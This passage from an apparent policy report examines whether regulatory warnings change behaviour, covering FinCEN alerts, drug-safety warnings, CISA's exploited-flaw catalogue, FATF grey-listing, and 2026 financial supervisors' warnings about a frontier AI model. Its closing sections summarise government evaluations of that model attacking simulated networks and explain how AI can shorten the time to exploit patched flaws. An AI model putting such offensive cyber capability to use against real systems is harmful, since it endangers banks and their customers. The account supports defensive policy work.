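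The ransomware figures are slightly more informative because FinCEN counted incidents as well as reports. The 7,395 reports concerned 4,194 incidents, so firms often reported the same attack more than once. From 2013 to 2021 FinCEN had received only 3,075 reports, but they covered about $2.4 billion, so the average sum per report fell from roughly $780,000 to $280,000. This fall is consistent with firms reporting smaller cases after the advisory of November 2021, but also with criminals attacking smaller victims.

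FinCEN could learn more about the effects of its alerts by searching the text of reports it already holds. It could count mentions of stolen cheques or deepfakes before and after the relevant alert, then compare the change with that for a similar fraud the alert did not mention. Gara and colleagues used a comparison group in their study of Italian banks, but they measured the effect of inspections, not alerts. An AI safety institute planning its first alert could avoid part of the problem by recording what firms are doing before it issues the alert.

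### Controls and losses

Evidence that banks changed their controls is mostly anecdotal. Drawing on the 2026 analysis, PYMNTS's *FinCEN Says Stopping Crypto Scams Means Catching How Customers Fund Them* reports that banks often discovered a scam only after the customer had lost a great deal. In some cases they talked the customer out of paying or recalled the money in time. One customer had withdrawn nearly $150,000 from a retirement account, borrowed against his house and taken out a personal loan for someone he believed was a romantic partner. A bank could build a control around that sequence of transactions. Neither the article nor FinCEN's announcement gives the number of banks that have done so or the number of payments they stopped. Examiners could collect this information, since they can read a bank's monitoring rules and ask when and why it added each one.

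Loss figures come from outside the reporting system and measure harm more directly, but they are no easier to connect to an alert. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the FBI recorded more than $8.6 billion in reported losses to investment scams for 2025, of which $7.2 billion involved cryptocurrency. The 2023 alert on pig butchering did not end the problem, though losses might have been higher without it.

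Even the level of harm before an alert can be uncertain. For victims aged 60 or over, the FBI received complaints of about $3 billion in losses in 2022, while AARP, an organisation for older Americans, estimated annual losses to elder exploitation at $28.3 billion. The Postal Service's count of large mail thefts is a better independent measure for stolen cheques. The count was 38,500 in the year to October 2022 and over 25,000 in the following six months, but that period ended a month after the alert, too soon to show an effect.

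FinCEN links firms' reports to 32 per cent of the FBI's complex financial crime investigations in fiscal year 2024 and to 16 per cent of its international terrorism investigations. These figures cover reports in general and don't separate out those prompted by an alert, so they don't measure the effect of alerts.

### Warnings about medicines

Researchers have studied warnings to doctors more rigorously, because health systems' prescription records show what doctors did before and after a warning. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its counterparts in other countries regularly publish notices about newly discovered drug risks. Doctors can usually still prescribe the drug, so such a notice is soft law for them, even where the regulator also orders the manufacturer to change the label.

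The stronger studies use a method called an interrupted time series. Researchers fit a line to prescribing before the warning, extend it to estimate what would have happened anyway, and measure how far actual prescribing departed from it:

prescribing in month t = a + b × t + c × (1 after the warning, 0 before) + d × (months since the warning)

Here a is the starting level, b is the existing trend, c is any sudden jump at the warning, and d is any change in the trend afterwards. In the invented fraud example, b is about 83 reports a month, and the simple comparison is wrong because it treats b as zero. Estimating all four terms still doesn't separate the warning's effect from the effects of anything else that happened at the same time, such as new clinical guidelines.

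*Differential Impact of Two Risk Communications on Antipsychotic Prescribing* applies this method to Scottish data from 2001 to 2011. Regulators had issued warnings in 2004 and 2009 about giving antipsychotic drugs to older people with dementia. The study found evidence that the warnings reduced prescribing, with much stronger evidence for the 2004 warning. The two warnings differed markedly in design and distribution, which may explain the difference. According to the study, this result agrees with earlier research on FDA warnings, which had more effect when they clearly specified what prescribers should do.

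Results across the field are more modest. *Prescribing Variation in General Practices in England*, a study of a warning about the bladder drug mirabegron, summarises the systematic reviews. Researchers have evaluated relatively few regulatory actions, most often those on antidepressants. Many studies compared prescribing before and after a warning without allowing for the existing trend, so they may have overstated the warning's effect. Studies with sounder designs, including the mirabegron study, tended to find smaller or mixed effects.

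The effect of an alert also depends on the type of response required. *End of an era of administering erythropoiesis stimulating agents*, a study of anaemia drugs given to US veterans with cancer, cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of others) which found that public health advisories often reduced the use of a drug but increased the monitoring of patients only briefly. A doctor can stop prescribing a drug with one decision, whereas monitoring takes work at every appointment. Other research cited in the study found that advisories affected new prescriptions but not patients already taking the drug, and that doctors sometimes switched patients to a different class of drug. If banks behave the same way, an alert will have more effect on how they open accounts than on how they monitor existing ones.

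By contrast, reports of elder exploitation to FinCEN rose from about 13,000 a month in the first year to an average of 15,993 a month in the next seven months. But US banks have an established legal duty to file reports, and the crime itself may have grown.

Doctors can also follow a warning and leave patients worse off. *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use Associated With US Food and Drug Administration* reports that use of varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking, fell after FDA warnings, by 38 per cent in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Some smokers who might have quit with the drug presumably kept smoking, and the study suggests that the decline may have harmed public health. Its estimate of lives lost rests on data from other groups of patients, and it could not separate the effects of the FDA's warnings from those of the veterans' health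 service's own notices or national trends. The comparable harm in banking is to honest customers whose accounts are closed, and FinCEN's counts also leave them out.

Medical evidence probably flatters alerts about crime, because side effects, unlike launderers, do not adapt to a published warning.

### The catalogue of exploited software flaws

In software security, which also involves adversaries, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) publishes the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a list of flaws that attackers are confirmed to be using. According to *KEVGraph* (2026), the catalogue had over 1,200 entries in March 2026, each giving the date CISA added the flaw and a deadline by which federal agencies must fix it. Private firms can see these deadlines but have no duty to meet them.

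This arrangement could support good studies if researchers choose their comparisons carefully. Federal agencies and private firms both have the information, so if agencies repair a listed flaw faster, the difference reflects their duty to repair it and any other differences between the two groups. To isolate the effect of the information, researchers could compare how fast private firms repair listed and unlisted flaws. But CISA lists a flaw because attackers are using it, and firms also hear about the attacks from software makers and the press, so they might have hurried without the catalogue.

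Comparing the same flaw before and after its listing requires reliable dates, which are scarce. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) tried to measure how long attackers use flaws before a fix exists. Most of the recorded exploitation dates were the dates when a catalogue listed the flaw, and 1,041 of them fell on days when a catalogue was listing or importing a backlog. A firm that had repaired such a flaw a year earlier would appear to have acted before the first attack, whether or not it had. In the first version of their measurement, 40 per cent of the exploitation dates were the dates when someone published attack code.

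For 59 flaws, evidence of a fix came after evidence of an attack, excluding backlog dates and cases where both fell on the same day in an unknown order. The median delay before a fix became available was 7.6 days, and users still had to install it.

*CVEs With a CVSS Score Greater Than or Equal to 9* (2026) reports that flaws in the most severe category took a median of 1,668 days to remedy, more than four and a half years. Even when software makers released a patch promptly, as with Log4Shell, organisations often took a long time to find out which of their systems were affected. Regulated sectors such as health care and telecommunications were faster, and the paper presumes that regulation gave them the incentive. This fits the view that warnings work best when a supervisor can enforce them, but those sectors may also have larger security teams. Neither paper tests whether a CISA listing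 makes private firms act sooner, so the long delays are not evidence that the catalogue is ineffective.

### Features that go with larger effects

| Feature of the warning | Evidence | How strong it is |
|---|---|---|
| It specifies an action | Earlier research on FDA warnings found larger effects, and *Differential Impact of Two Risk Communications on Antipsychotic Prescribing* agrees | The best supported of the four, but observational and from medicine |
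| It goes to named recipients | The two Scottish warnings differed in distribution and apparently in effect | Weak, because they also differed in design |
| It sets a deadline | CISA sets dates for federal agencies, and regulated sectors repair flaws faster | Very weak, because neither fact isolates the deadline |
| The authority follows up | Gara and colleagues found that Italian banks reported more after inspections, notably when the authority then intervened | Good for inspections, which had a comparison group, but indirect for alerts |

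The findings on specific action and follow-up also have plausible explanations. A doctor told to review every patient on a certain drug knows when the job is done, while one told to "be aware" of a risk may do nothing. Follow-up could help keep monitoring from lapsing, since somebody will ask about it later.

Real warnings usually combine several of these features, so their separate effects are hard to estimate. The ECB's July 2026 letter to the largest euro-area banks had all four. If those banks improve their defences more than others, the letter will be part of the reason, but nobody will be able to tell how much of the improvement the deadline caused.

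A supervisor could measure the effect of a reply deadline by sending the same alert to every firm, asking a randomly chosen half to reply by a fixed date, and later comparing how many firms in each half had changed their controls. Every firm would still receive the warning.

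## How warnings and standards spread across borders

A supervisor can test its alerts that way only on firms it supervises. FinCEN has no authority over an online casino on the Isle of Man or a gold dealer in Singapore, yet parts of its 2024 deepfake alert fed into a report that regulators in both places sent to their firms. Warnings and standards cross borders by four main routes:

- Copying: an authority finds a foreign text useful and passes it on to its own firms, whole or in part.
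- Peer review: officials from several countries examine another country's rules and results, and tell it what to correct.
- Market pressure: banks and investors avoid a country because an official body has pointed out weaknesses in its controls, although nobody has ordered them to.
- Coercion: a powerful state, or a group of them, threatens a country with some cost unless it changes its rules.

*Transnational diffusion*, a survey of political science research, lists four mechanisms by which policies spread between countries: coercion, competition, learning and emulation. A government that copies another's rule may be learning, if it adopts the rule because it has seen it work. It may also be emulating, if it adopts the rule because respectable governments have it, and then it may not care much whether the rule works.

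### The path of the deepfake indicators

Besides its nine red flags, FinCEN's alert lists account behaviour that led banks to re-check documents and find forgeries. The list includes logins from an internet address that didn't fit the customer's profile, coordinated activity across similar accounts, and hard-to-reverse withdrawals made immediately after a deposit.

Thirteen months after FinCEN's alert, FATF included a paragraph of warning signs in its horizon scan, citing the alert and another from Luxembourg's financial intelligence unit in a footnote. The paragraph closely follows FinCEN's list of account behaviour but reverses the direction of the transactions in two of the signs. FinCEN described rapid transactions by newly opened accounts, while FATF described rapid transactions to them. FinCEN described large payments to risky payees such as gambling sites, while FATF described large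 volumes "originating from high-risk payees". A bank that programmed FATF's version would watch for money arriving from gambling sites, although FinCEN's evidence was about money going to them.

FATF left out every FinCEN sign that concerns the forgery itself, such as the mismatched photo, the contradictory documents and the webcam plugin. It presents the signs it kept as a way to detect deepfakes, but they would fit almost any kind of account fraud. It also left out FinCEN's caution that no single red flag proves anything, and the key term that analysts use to find related reports. That term would have been no use outside the US, but FATF suggested no replacement, so analysts in other countries have no common way to find the reports that its scan prompts. FATF added case studies from several countries, advice on stronger identity checks, and one new sign, different customers using the same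 device, which may have come from Luxembourg.

On 29 January 2026 the Isle of Man's Gambling Supervision Commission published a summary of the scan for the gambling operators it regulates. The summary, *FATF release AI and Deepfake Horizon Scan* (Isle of Man GSC, 2026), includes none of the scan's warning signs. The Commission urges operators to read the full document, which it says has typologies and flags relevant to their sector. An operator that reads only the summary learns mainly that it should train staff, cooperate with others and adopt better detection tools.

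On 26 March, Singapore's Ministry of Law wrote to the dealers in precious stones and metals that it supervises. Its *FATF Publications* (2026) covers the scan and a FATF report on stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to hold a steady price. It has no warning signs either, but it sets out the law. Dealers must check a customer's identity when they suspect laundering, doubt information they collected earlier, or are paid more than S$20,000 in digital tokens. They must apply stricter checks to high-risk customers and promptly report suspicious ones. FinCEN's non-binding alert thus reached Singapore's dealers with almost none of its original content, but alongside binding duties.

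An online casino could probably have used the signs if someone had sent them, because it has customer accounts, login data and payment records, much as a bank does. A jeweller might have found them harder to use, since it may see a customer only once, in person.

| Warning sign | In FinCEN's alert | In FATF's scan | Useful to an online casino? | Useful to a jeweller's shop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
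| Identity documents contradict one another | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Photo does not fit the date of birth | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Webcam plugin during a live video check | Yes | No | Yes, if it checks customers by video | No |
| Internet address does not fit the customer's profile | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only for online sales |
| Rapid transactions and new accounts | By the account | To the account | Yes, in either version | No |
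| Large payments and gambling sites | To the sites | From "high-risk payees" | Hardly, since it is the gambling site | No |
| Withdrawal straight after a deposit | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Several customers share a device | No | Yes | Yes | Only for online sales |

FATF's selection happens to suit the casino fairly well. A player who deposits money and withdraws it without gambling much is an obvious suspect, and one of FATF's scenarios has criminals moving stolen money through gambling platforms with the help of deepfakes. The selection is less useful to the jeweller, because FATF dropped the signs in FinCEN's alert that a shop assistant could check by looking at a passport. To find them, a dealer in Singapore would have to open the scan, notice a footnote on its eighth page and follow it to a US government website. The ministry also referred dealers to earlier papers on deepfakes by Singapore's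 central bank, which may fill some of the gap.

Both regulators passed on the scan voluntarily, and copying of this kind takes few resources, but it was slow. US banks began to report more suspected deepfakes in 2023, and Singapore's dealers did not receive their notice until 2026. FATF gave the warning a far wider audience than FinCEN has, and could have avoided most of the damage by reprinting FinCEN's list as an annex.

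### How mutual evaluation works

FATF's Recommendations have more force across borders than its reports do. The regional bodies evaluate their members using FATF's method, so more than 200 jurisdictions all undergo mutual evaluations.

*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui 2026), a working paper from the Inter-American Development Bank, describes the steps of a FATF evaluation. The secretariat sets the timetable at least six months before the assessors visit, and the country sends in its laws, statistics and other evidence. About five experts, including a lawyer, a financial specialist and someone from law enforcement, then spend around ten working days in the country. Over at least the next 27 weeks, the country negotiates with the assessors over the draft report and outside reviewers comment on it. The plenary, the meeting of FATF's members, then discusses the report and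 has the final say over its wording.

FATF's *Mutual Evaluations* explains that a country must prove to the other members that it complies, and this burden stays with the country throughout the evaluation. Assessors don't need to show that a government has failed to comply, so a government that keeps poor records will do badly even if its police are good.

FATF may put a country with serious weaknesses on its grey list if the country commits to correcting them by agreed deadlines. The grey list does not restrict transactions. FATF puts countries that don't cooperate on its black list and asks other governments to apply stricter checks to business with them or, in the worst cases, countermeasures. In February 2021, the black list had two countries, Iran and North Korea, and the grey list had nineteen.

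FATF's first list was more confrontational. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2024), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, recount that members declared it a success, although some listed countries complied and others did so only partially or not at all. FATF added no more countries after 2002 and had removed them all by 2006. It then dropped the process, largely because the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) strongly criticised it. From 2007 it based its lists on mutual evaluations, so a listed country could at least see the findings against it.

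FATF's early blacklist is the clearest case of coercion. The political scientist Jason Sharman argues, according to Ujan Natik's review of his book, that blacklisting was not legally binding but had financial consequences harsh enough to coerce countries anyway. Nauru, a small Pacific state, gave way after FATF listed it. But the US had also imposed its own financial embargo on Nauru, so the case is weak evidence of what a list can do by itself.

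### What grey-listing costs a country

Julia Morse, a political scientist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, has given the fullest account of how a list with no legal force could change national laws. According to UCLA's summary of her book *The Bankers' Blacklist*, banks around the world use FATF's list to move business away from listed countries. A listed country's own banks then find it harder to borrow abroad, so they lobby their government for new laws, and compliance improves substantially. The banks' self-interest would explain how FATF, which has a staff of 65 according to Lawfare's review of the book, influences so many governments.

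The theory requires that listing reduce the money flowing into a country. A simple before-and-after comparison can't establish this, because countries with weak controls often have other troubles that put investors off. Kida and Paetzold (2021) tried to separate the effect of listing from those other troubles in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an IMF working paper. They collected quarterly figures from 2000 to 2017 for 89 mostly emerging and developing countries. Because of missing data, the main estimate covers 81 countries, 28 of which FATF had listed.

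They had 2,842 candidate variables to control for, including interest rates, exchange rates and credit ratings in various combinations, which is far too many for an ordinary regression. They therefore used the lasso, a machine learning method that picks the coefficients that minimise

average of (actual inflow − predicted inflow)² + λ × sum of the absolute sizes of the coefficients

The second term is a penalty for complexity, and λ sets how heavy it is. Most coefficients fall to zero, which leaves the few variables that predict inflows best. The danger is that the lasso may discard a variable that is only weakly related to inflows but strongly related to listing, and the regression would then credit its effect to the list. Kida and Paetzold guarded against this in three steps:

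1. They used the lasso to find the variables that predict capital inflows.
2. They used it again to find the variables that predict grey-listing.
3. They ran an ordinary regression of inflows on grey-listing, with every variable from either step as a control.

Kida and Paetzold estimated that capital inflows fall by 7.6 per cent of quarterly GDP when FATF lists a country, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 4.6 to 10.5 per cent. A country that produces $40 billion a year would therefore receive about $760 million less per quarter. Only a quarter of emerging and developing countries suffered a bigger quarterly fall in the global financial crisis. The interval describes the uncertainty about the average effect, so individual countries could fall well outside it, although Kida and Paetzold take it to mean that most listed countries lose an amount in this range.

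The estimate depends on which quarters count as "listed". In the main version, the listed period starts three quarters before FATF's announcement, because investors may see the listing coming, and ends three quarters after it. A period this long also picks up the effects of any other bad events around that time that the controls missed. When the period is cut to one quarter on each side, the estimate shrinks to 4.8 per cent. Listed quarters also make up only about 0.7 per cent of the data, although the result changed little when Kida and Paetzold artificially raised that share.

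Lagarda and Verastegui's newer estimate is much smaller. They used a similar method and also tested whether flows changed abruptly when FATF published its list, with data on 86 countries, 45 of them listed at some point. Banking and capital inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, or $130 million to $260 million a quarter in the same invented country. After FATF removed a country from the list, inflows recovered only 40 to 70 per cent of the loss, probably because a foreign bank finds it easier to end a relationship than to rebuild one. Some of the missing money may have moved into cryptocurrency or informal transfer systems, where it is harder to monitor.

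Other researchers have found that listing countries has a smaller effect, or none. Kida and Paetzold's survey of earlier work includes a study of 38 tax havens that found little systematic effect, and one of international payment messages that found listed countries received 7 to 10 per cent fewer payments. It also includes Morse's estimate that bank inflows fell by 15 to 16 per cent, which rests on ten listed countries. When Case-Ruchala and Nance re-examined that result with many more countries, the effect disappeared. They point out that banks consult dozens of official lists and buy detailed data on individual clients, so one more list of countries may add little.

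The estimates vary too widely to average, but the better-designed ones mostly point to some loss of inflows. Fear of the loss may matter more than its size. La Trobe University's *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024), commissioned by Germany's development agency, describes stories of economic damage as a strategic tool. In some countries, businesses and civil society groups used the threat of this damage to press their governments to comply. A finance minister who expects a crisis will push a law through parliament whether or not the crisis would have come. This pressure would weaken if ministers became convinced that listing does little economic damage.

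### Rules that do not fit

Lagarda and Verastegui found that the losses were concentrated in developing countries and trade-dependent economies. The countries under the most pressure to adopt FATF's rules therefore often have the fewest officials to administer them.

In *The Money Laundry*, Sharman (2011) argues that anti-money-laundering policies have few benefits and high costs, which fall hardest on poor countries. To test the rules, he asked firms in many countries to set up anonymous shell companies for him, which FATF's standards are supposed to prevent. Of 102 valid replies, 41 did not ask for proof of identity, according to Farid Abilov's review of the book.

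In a passage that WealthBriefing quotes, Sharman says poor states adopt rules that their firms ignore to avoid international censure, spare their officials embarrassment at foreign meetings and reassure nervous foreign banks. The publisher's description on AbeBooks calls the policy "functionally useless but symbolically valuable" to them. On this account, peer review and market pressure do change laws, but they lead states to copy rules without necessarily enforcing them. A foreign bank can see whether a country has the law but can't easily see whether anyone enforces it.

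The shell-company test covered only one part of the system, and FATF's own effectiveness ratings on company ownership confirm that this part is weak. The test doesn't show that reports of suspicious transactions are equally useless. Sharman himself saw some potential in them. *Corruption and Anti-Money-Laundering Systems* (2009), which he co-wrote, calls anti-money-laundering systems a "luxury good" for developing countries, but also notes that they give the authorities access to far more financial information, which could help in cases against corrupt officials.

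Another criticism concerns the evaluations themselves. Halliday, Levi and Reuter (2014), in *Global Surveillance of Dirty Money*, studied how assessors worked in the round that ended in 2012. The IMF, which carries out some of the evaluations, gave the researchers access to its staff and documents but did not fund them. The researchers conducted more than 65 interviews in the IMF's legal department and looked closely at four countries' assessments, which they admit are not a representative sample.

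They found that assessors looked almost entirely at whether a country had the required laws and agencies, and hardly ever at whether these made a difference. In 2008, for example, assessors marked Mauritius down because its regulations were not explicit enough about money-changing businesses, without asking whether anyone was laundering large sums through them. Countries with severe corruption received similar ratings on core Recommendations to countries with little corruption. No serious research had shown that countries with better scores had less money laundering.

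Most of the data needed for a better evaluation didn't exist. When IMF staff surveyed 48 governments, only 21 per cent had an estimate of the total proceeds of crime, and 31 per cent could say how many suspected laundering cases they had. Even numbers that looked solid were hard to compare. Some countries tell banks to report any concern, while others expect them to investigate first, so a low count of reports may reflect a stricter threshold. Yet the assessments that Halliday and colleagues examined treated the average count as best practice. A country could therefore improve its standing by getting its banks to file more reports, which encourages defensive filing.

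Many assessors evaluated only one country in the whole round, so they had little chance to learn what was normal. FATF also expected every country to adopt the same rules, although many IMF staff agreed that the rules were unlikely to achieve their purpose in a country with high corruption or without the rule of law.

### FATF's replies and reforms

FATF conceded much of this before the criticism appeared in print. In 2013 it issued a method that rates effectiveness separately from technical compliance. The method also made it possible for governments to reach the goal by their own means, which partly answers Sharman. Halliday and colleagues considered it a major advance, but warned that assessors who could not find evidence of results might fall back on counting activities.

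FATF now describes effectiveness as the main component of an evaluation and the focus of the assessors' visit. It has also sought to make its assessments "more timely, effective and risk-based", according to *It's Time to Reform and Refocus the Financial Action Task Force*, from the British security think tank RUSI. A fifth round of evaluations, which puts still more weight on results, began in late 2025 and will take nearly six years. The UK will be evaluated in 2027, and RUSI's *Opening the Door* reports that it is the first country to open the process to researchers and wider civic groups. This could help with the weak data if the assessors use what outsiders send them and other governments open their evaluations too.

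Better evaluations haven't yet produced evidence that the anti-money-laundering system reduces crime, so the hardest objection to it still stands. *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025), on the Global Anticorruption Blog, reports Peter Reuter and Mirko Nazzari's conclusion that there is no evidence the laws have deterred laundering. They partly blame the US and other wealthy countries, which pressed poorer ones to adopt costly controls while failing to apply critical parts themselves. The US decision to stop collecting the names of its own companies' owners is an example of that failure.

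El Khoury (2026), a senior lawyer in the IMF's legal department, which helps to run the system, is no more optimistic. In *Dirty Money and Policy Gaps*, a review of a book on laundering, El Khoury writes that decades of effort have not meaningfully reduced it and that the usual estimate of 2 to 5 per cent of world GDP has stayed about the same. These estimates are too rough to detect a moderate improvement, and nobody knows how much laundering there would be without the rules. A standard can evidently reach some 200 jurisdictions without anyone being able to show that it works.

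### Which routes need a list

Regulators can copy each other's warnings without a standard-setting body. The Isle of Man and Singapore could have copied the red flags directly from FinCEN's website and gotten a better list. A central body mainly helps small regulators that lack the staff to follow what dozens of foreign agencies publish.

Peer review needs an agreed standard and governments willing to let others judge them, but it doesn't need a public blacklist. FATF began monitoring its members in 1991, years before it first blacklisted anyone. Officials had to explain their failings to colleagues they would meet again at the next plenary. Without a blacklist, peer review works mainly on governments that want to stay in the group.

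Market pressure depends most on a short, public list of high-risk countries from a body that banks trust, because a bank in New York won't read a long evaluation of every country where its customers do business. Banks act on the list because their own supervisors can fine them for dealing carelessly with those countries. A list of countries with poor AI oversight would have no such effect unless the companies reading it faced a similar risk.

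A powerful state can coerce others without a list, as the US did with Nauru. A list mostly makes the threat look less arbitrary and helps allies join in.

The international network of AI safety institutes has no binding standard and no list of offending countries, so copying is its easiest way to spread warnings and standards. Financial supervisors relied on copying when they issued their warnings about frontier AI in 2026, also without such a list.

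## Financial supervisors' 2026 warnings about frontier AI

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Within three months, financial authorities in the US, Canada, Australia, the UK and the EU had warned banks about it or similar models. They agreed on the danger and largely on what banks should do, but differed widely in how much pressure they put on banks to do it.

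### From a private meeting to a letter with a deadline

US officials acted first, in a private meeting. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports that on the day of Anthropic's announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell summoned the heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs to the Treasury. JPMorgan's Jamie Dimon could not attend. The Pentagon had earlier labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, but some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that the government feared for the whole financial system rather than continuing that dispute.

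The public learned of Bessent and Powell's meeting with bank CEOs from anonymous sources later that week. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports that Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, then confirmed the meeting on television and said the two had wanted to make sure the bankers knew about the risks. Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, a legal commentary, treats the meeting as a private briefing of five systemically important banks. Such a briefing takes a day to arrange, but it leaves no public text for the thousands of other US banks to act on.

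Authorities in Canada, Australia and the UK also issued warnings. The Bank of Canada met the country's major banks on 10 April, and later that month their supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), issued a bulletin, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On 30 April the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority wrote to all the banks, insurers and pension trustees it regulates (APRA, 2026). Australia's markets regulator, ASIC, sent an open letter on 8 May. A week later, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, Bank of England and Treasury issued a joint statement.

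The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) adopted its warning, *Systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026), on 25 June and published it on 7 July, the same day the European Central Bank (ECB) wrote to bank chief executives. The two bodies evidently worked together, because the warning describes the ECB's request for action plans as already made, even though it was adopted twelve days before the date on the ECB's letter.

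APRA issued its warning 23 days after Anthropic's announcement, the UK authorities after 38 days and the ECB after 91. FinCEN had waited for reported cases before issuing its deepfake alert, while the supervisors in 2026 acted on what Anthropic and outside testers had found a model could do. The ESRB described three hypothetical scenarios but no actual attack on a bank by such a model, and it cautioned that including the scenarios implied nothing about their likelihood. In the mildest, criminals use frontier models to rob small banks and cryptocurrency firms, and one bank fails.

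### The shrinking time to repair

The supervisors worried mostly about how much time banks have to patch software flaws, and ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), the analytical note behind the warning, explains why. A researcher who finds a serious flaw normally tells the software maker first and often allows it 90 days to write a patch. Once the flaw is public, attackers have traditionally needed days or weeks to turn it into a working attack. Banks use that time to test the patch before installing it, because a bad patch can take down a payment system.

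Frontier models could reduce this time in two ways. They find more flaws, so more patches arrive at once. They can also help attackers work backwards from a patch, since the changed code shows where the flaw was. According to the ESRB, current models can reportedly shorten the whole process to much less than a day.

A bank can then install patches without testing them and risk an outage, or test them first and stay exposed in the meantime. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in July 2024 cost Fortune 500 companies alone more than $5 billion by some estimates. The number of patches matters as much as their speed. For example, a bank that can test and install 20 critical patches a week can keep up if it usually receives 15. If frontier models raised that number to 45, its backlog would grow by 25 a week, reaching about 200 known critical flaws after two months.

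The texts therefore advise banks to patch faster, keep an accurate list of their systems, check that their software suppliers can keep up, and practise recovering from an attack. They also advise banks to divide their networks into sections, so that an intruder who gets into one cannot easily reach the others. OSFI recommended this especially where a bank cannot patch at once.

### How much each authority demanded

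OSFI gave the gentlest warning. Under each heading, its bulletin listed measures that banks "can consider", such as faster testing of patches or stronger login checks. It used "we expect" only for duties already in OSFI's published guidelines on technology, resilience and suppliers, and cited the relevant principles by number. A Canadian bank could therefore reject every listed measure and still meet OSFI's expectations, as long as it managed the risk some other way.

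The UK statement is harder to interpret. The authorities wrote that firms "need to take action" and should be taking "active steps" on governance, vulnerabilities, suppliers, protection and recovery. They added in a footnote that the statement is "not intended to introduce new expectations" and only brings together existing messages. A bank's lawyer could cite the footnote to show that nothing had changed, while a compliance officer could reasonably treat the statement as a list of questions for the next examination. Both readings are defensible because the UK's operational resilience rules were already in force but are general enough for the statement to add detail.

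APRA made the most explicit threat, writing that it will take stronger supervisory action and, where appropriate, "pursue enforcement" if firms fail to manage AI risks adequately. But only one paragraph of its letter covers Mythos. Most of the letter is about firms' own use of AI, which APRA had reviewed at a group of large institutions in late 2025, months before the Mythos announcement. The review allowed APRA to describe weaknesses it had seen, which the other supervisors mostly could not do. For example, boards were relying on vendors' presentations, and login controls had not been adjusted for AI agents.

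The ESRB called its text "a warning of a general nature". It asked financial authorities to ensure that banks' boards were committed to dealing with the risk, and promised to reassess that risk every quarter. The ESRB does not supervise banks itself, so it depends on supervisors such as the ECB to act.

The ECB demanded the most. Buch asked banks for an action plan by 31 October and told them to immediately fix the weaknesses examiners had already found. She promised that the ECB would compare all the plans and share its conclusions. The request was based on binding rules in DORA, the EU regulation on financial firms' technology risks.

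Although banks had to send a plan, the ECB left its content largely to them. An annex covers six areas, from protecting internet-facing systems to crisis management, but the ECB offered its specific measures only "for consideration". To give banks' technology staff time for the new work, the ECB also moved its annual questionnaire on IT risk from September 2026 to February 2027 and offered to consider adjusting inspections case by case. None of the other authorities offered their firms comparable relief.

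| Text | Wording for firms | Existing rules or guidelines behind it | Promised follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSFI bulletin, April | "Can consider" the listed measures | Guidelines on technology, resilience and suppliers | More information as it becomes available |
| APRA letter, 30 April | "Expects", often "at a minimum" | Prudential standards | Reviews, and enforcement where appropriate |
| UK joint statement, 15 May | "Should" and "need to", but no new expectations | Operational resilience rules | Monitoring and talks with an industry group |
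| ESRB warning, 25 June | "Should", mostly to authorities | DORA and other EU laws | Quarterly reassessment |
| ECB letter, 7 July | Submit a plan by 31 October | DORA | Discussion and monitoring of each plan, and a comparison of them all |

Journalists have treated the ECB's letter as binding. EconoTimes' *ECB Reviews Euro-Area Banks' Plans for Frontier AI Cyber Risks* (2026), for example, calls it a "directive", which in EU law is a type of legislation. The mistake is understandable because banks had little practical freedom to refuse.

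The supervisors also drew on one another's work and on that of cybersecurity agencies. A second annex to the ECB's letter lists 13 foreign and European texts, including the UK joint statement, advisories from Singapore, Canada and Australia, and three posts by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Banks could find more detail in these texts than in the ECB's letter, although a small bank may not have the staff to read them all.

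### A government test in the warnings

UK AISI, the British AI safety institute, tested Mythos Preview in April. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a system that the testers have prepared, and longer attacks, in which it has to chain many steps together. According to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*, Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 per cent of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was less effective at the longer attacks.

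To test longer attacks, the institute uses simulated networks called cyber ranges. One, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network, and an attack on it takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

Two financial authorities used this work. OSFI listed the April evaluation among eleven related links at the end of its bulletin. The ESRB's note reports that models released at the end of 2025 completed 34 per cent of "The Last Ones" on average, or about 11 of the 32 steps, while the latest models could complete them all on the same budget. It also reproduces the institute's chart of steps completed against the amount of text a model processes, a rough measure of cost.

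The ESRB's comparison makes the jump look slightly more clear-cut than it was, because it sets the average performance of the older models against the best performance of the newer ones and omits the failed attempts. In May, UK AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos also finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, the first time any model had completed it.

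The May results also replaced the ones OSFI had linked to, which concerned an earlier version of the same model. UK AISI noted that its estimates can change without a new release, because developers keep improving a model under the same name. The test figures a supervisor cites may be out of date within weeks, though in 2026 the later figures only strengthened the warning.

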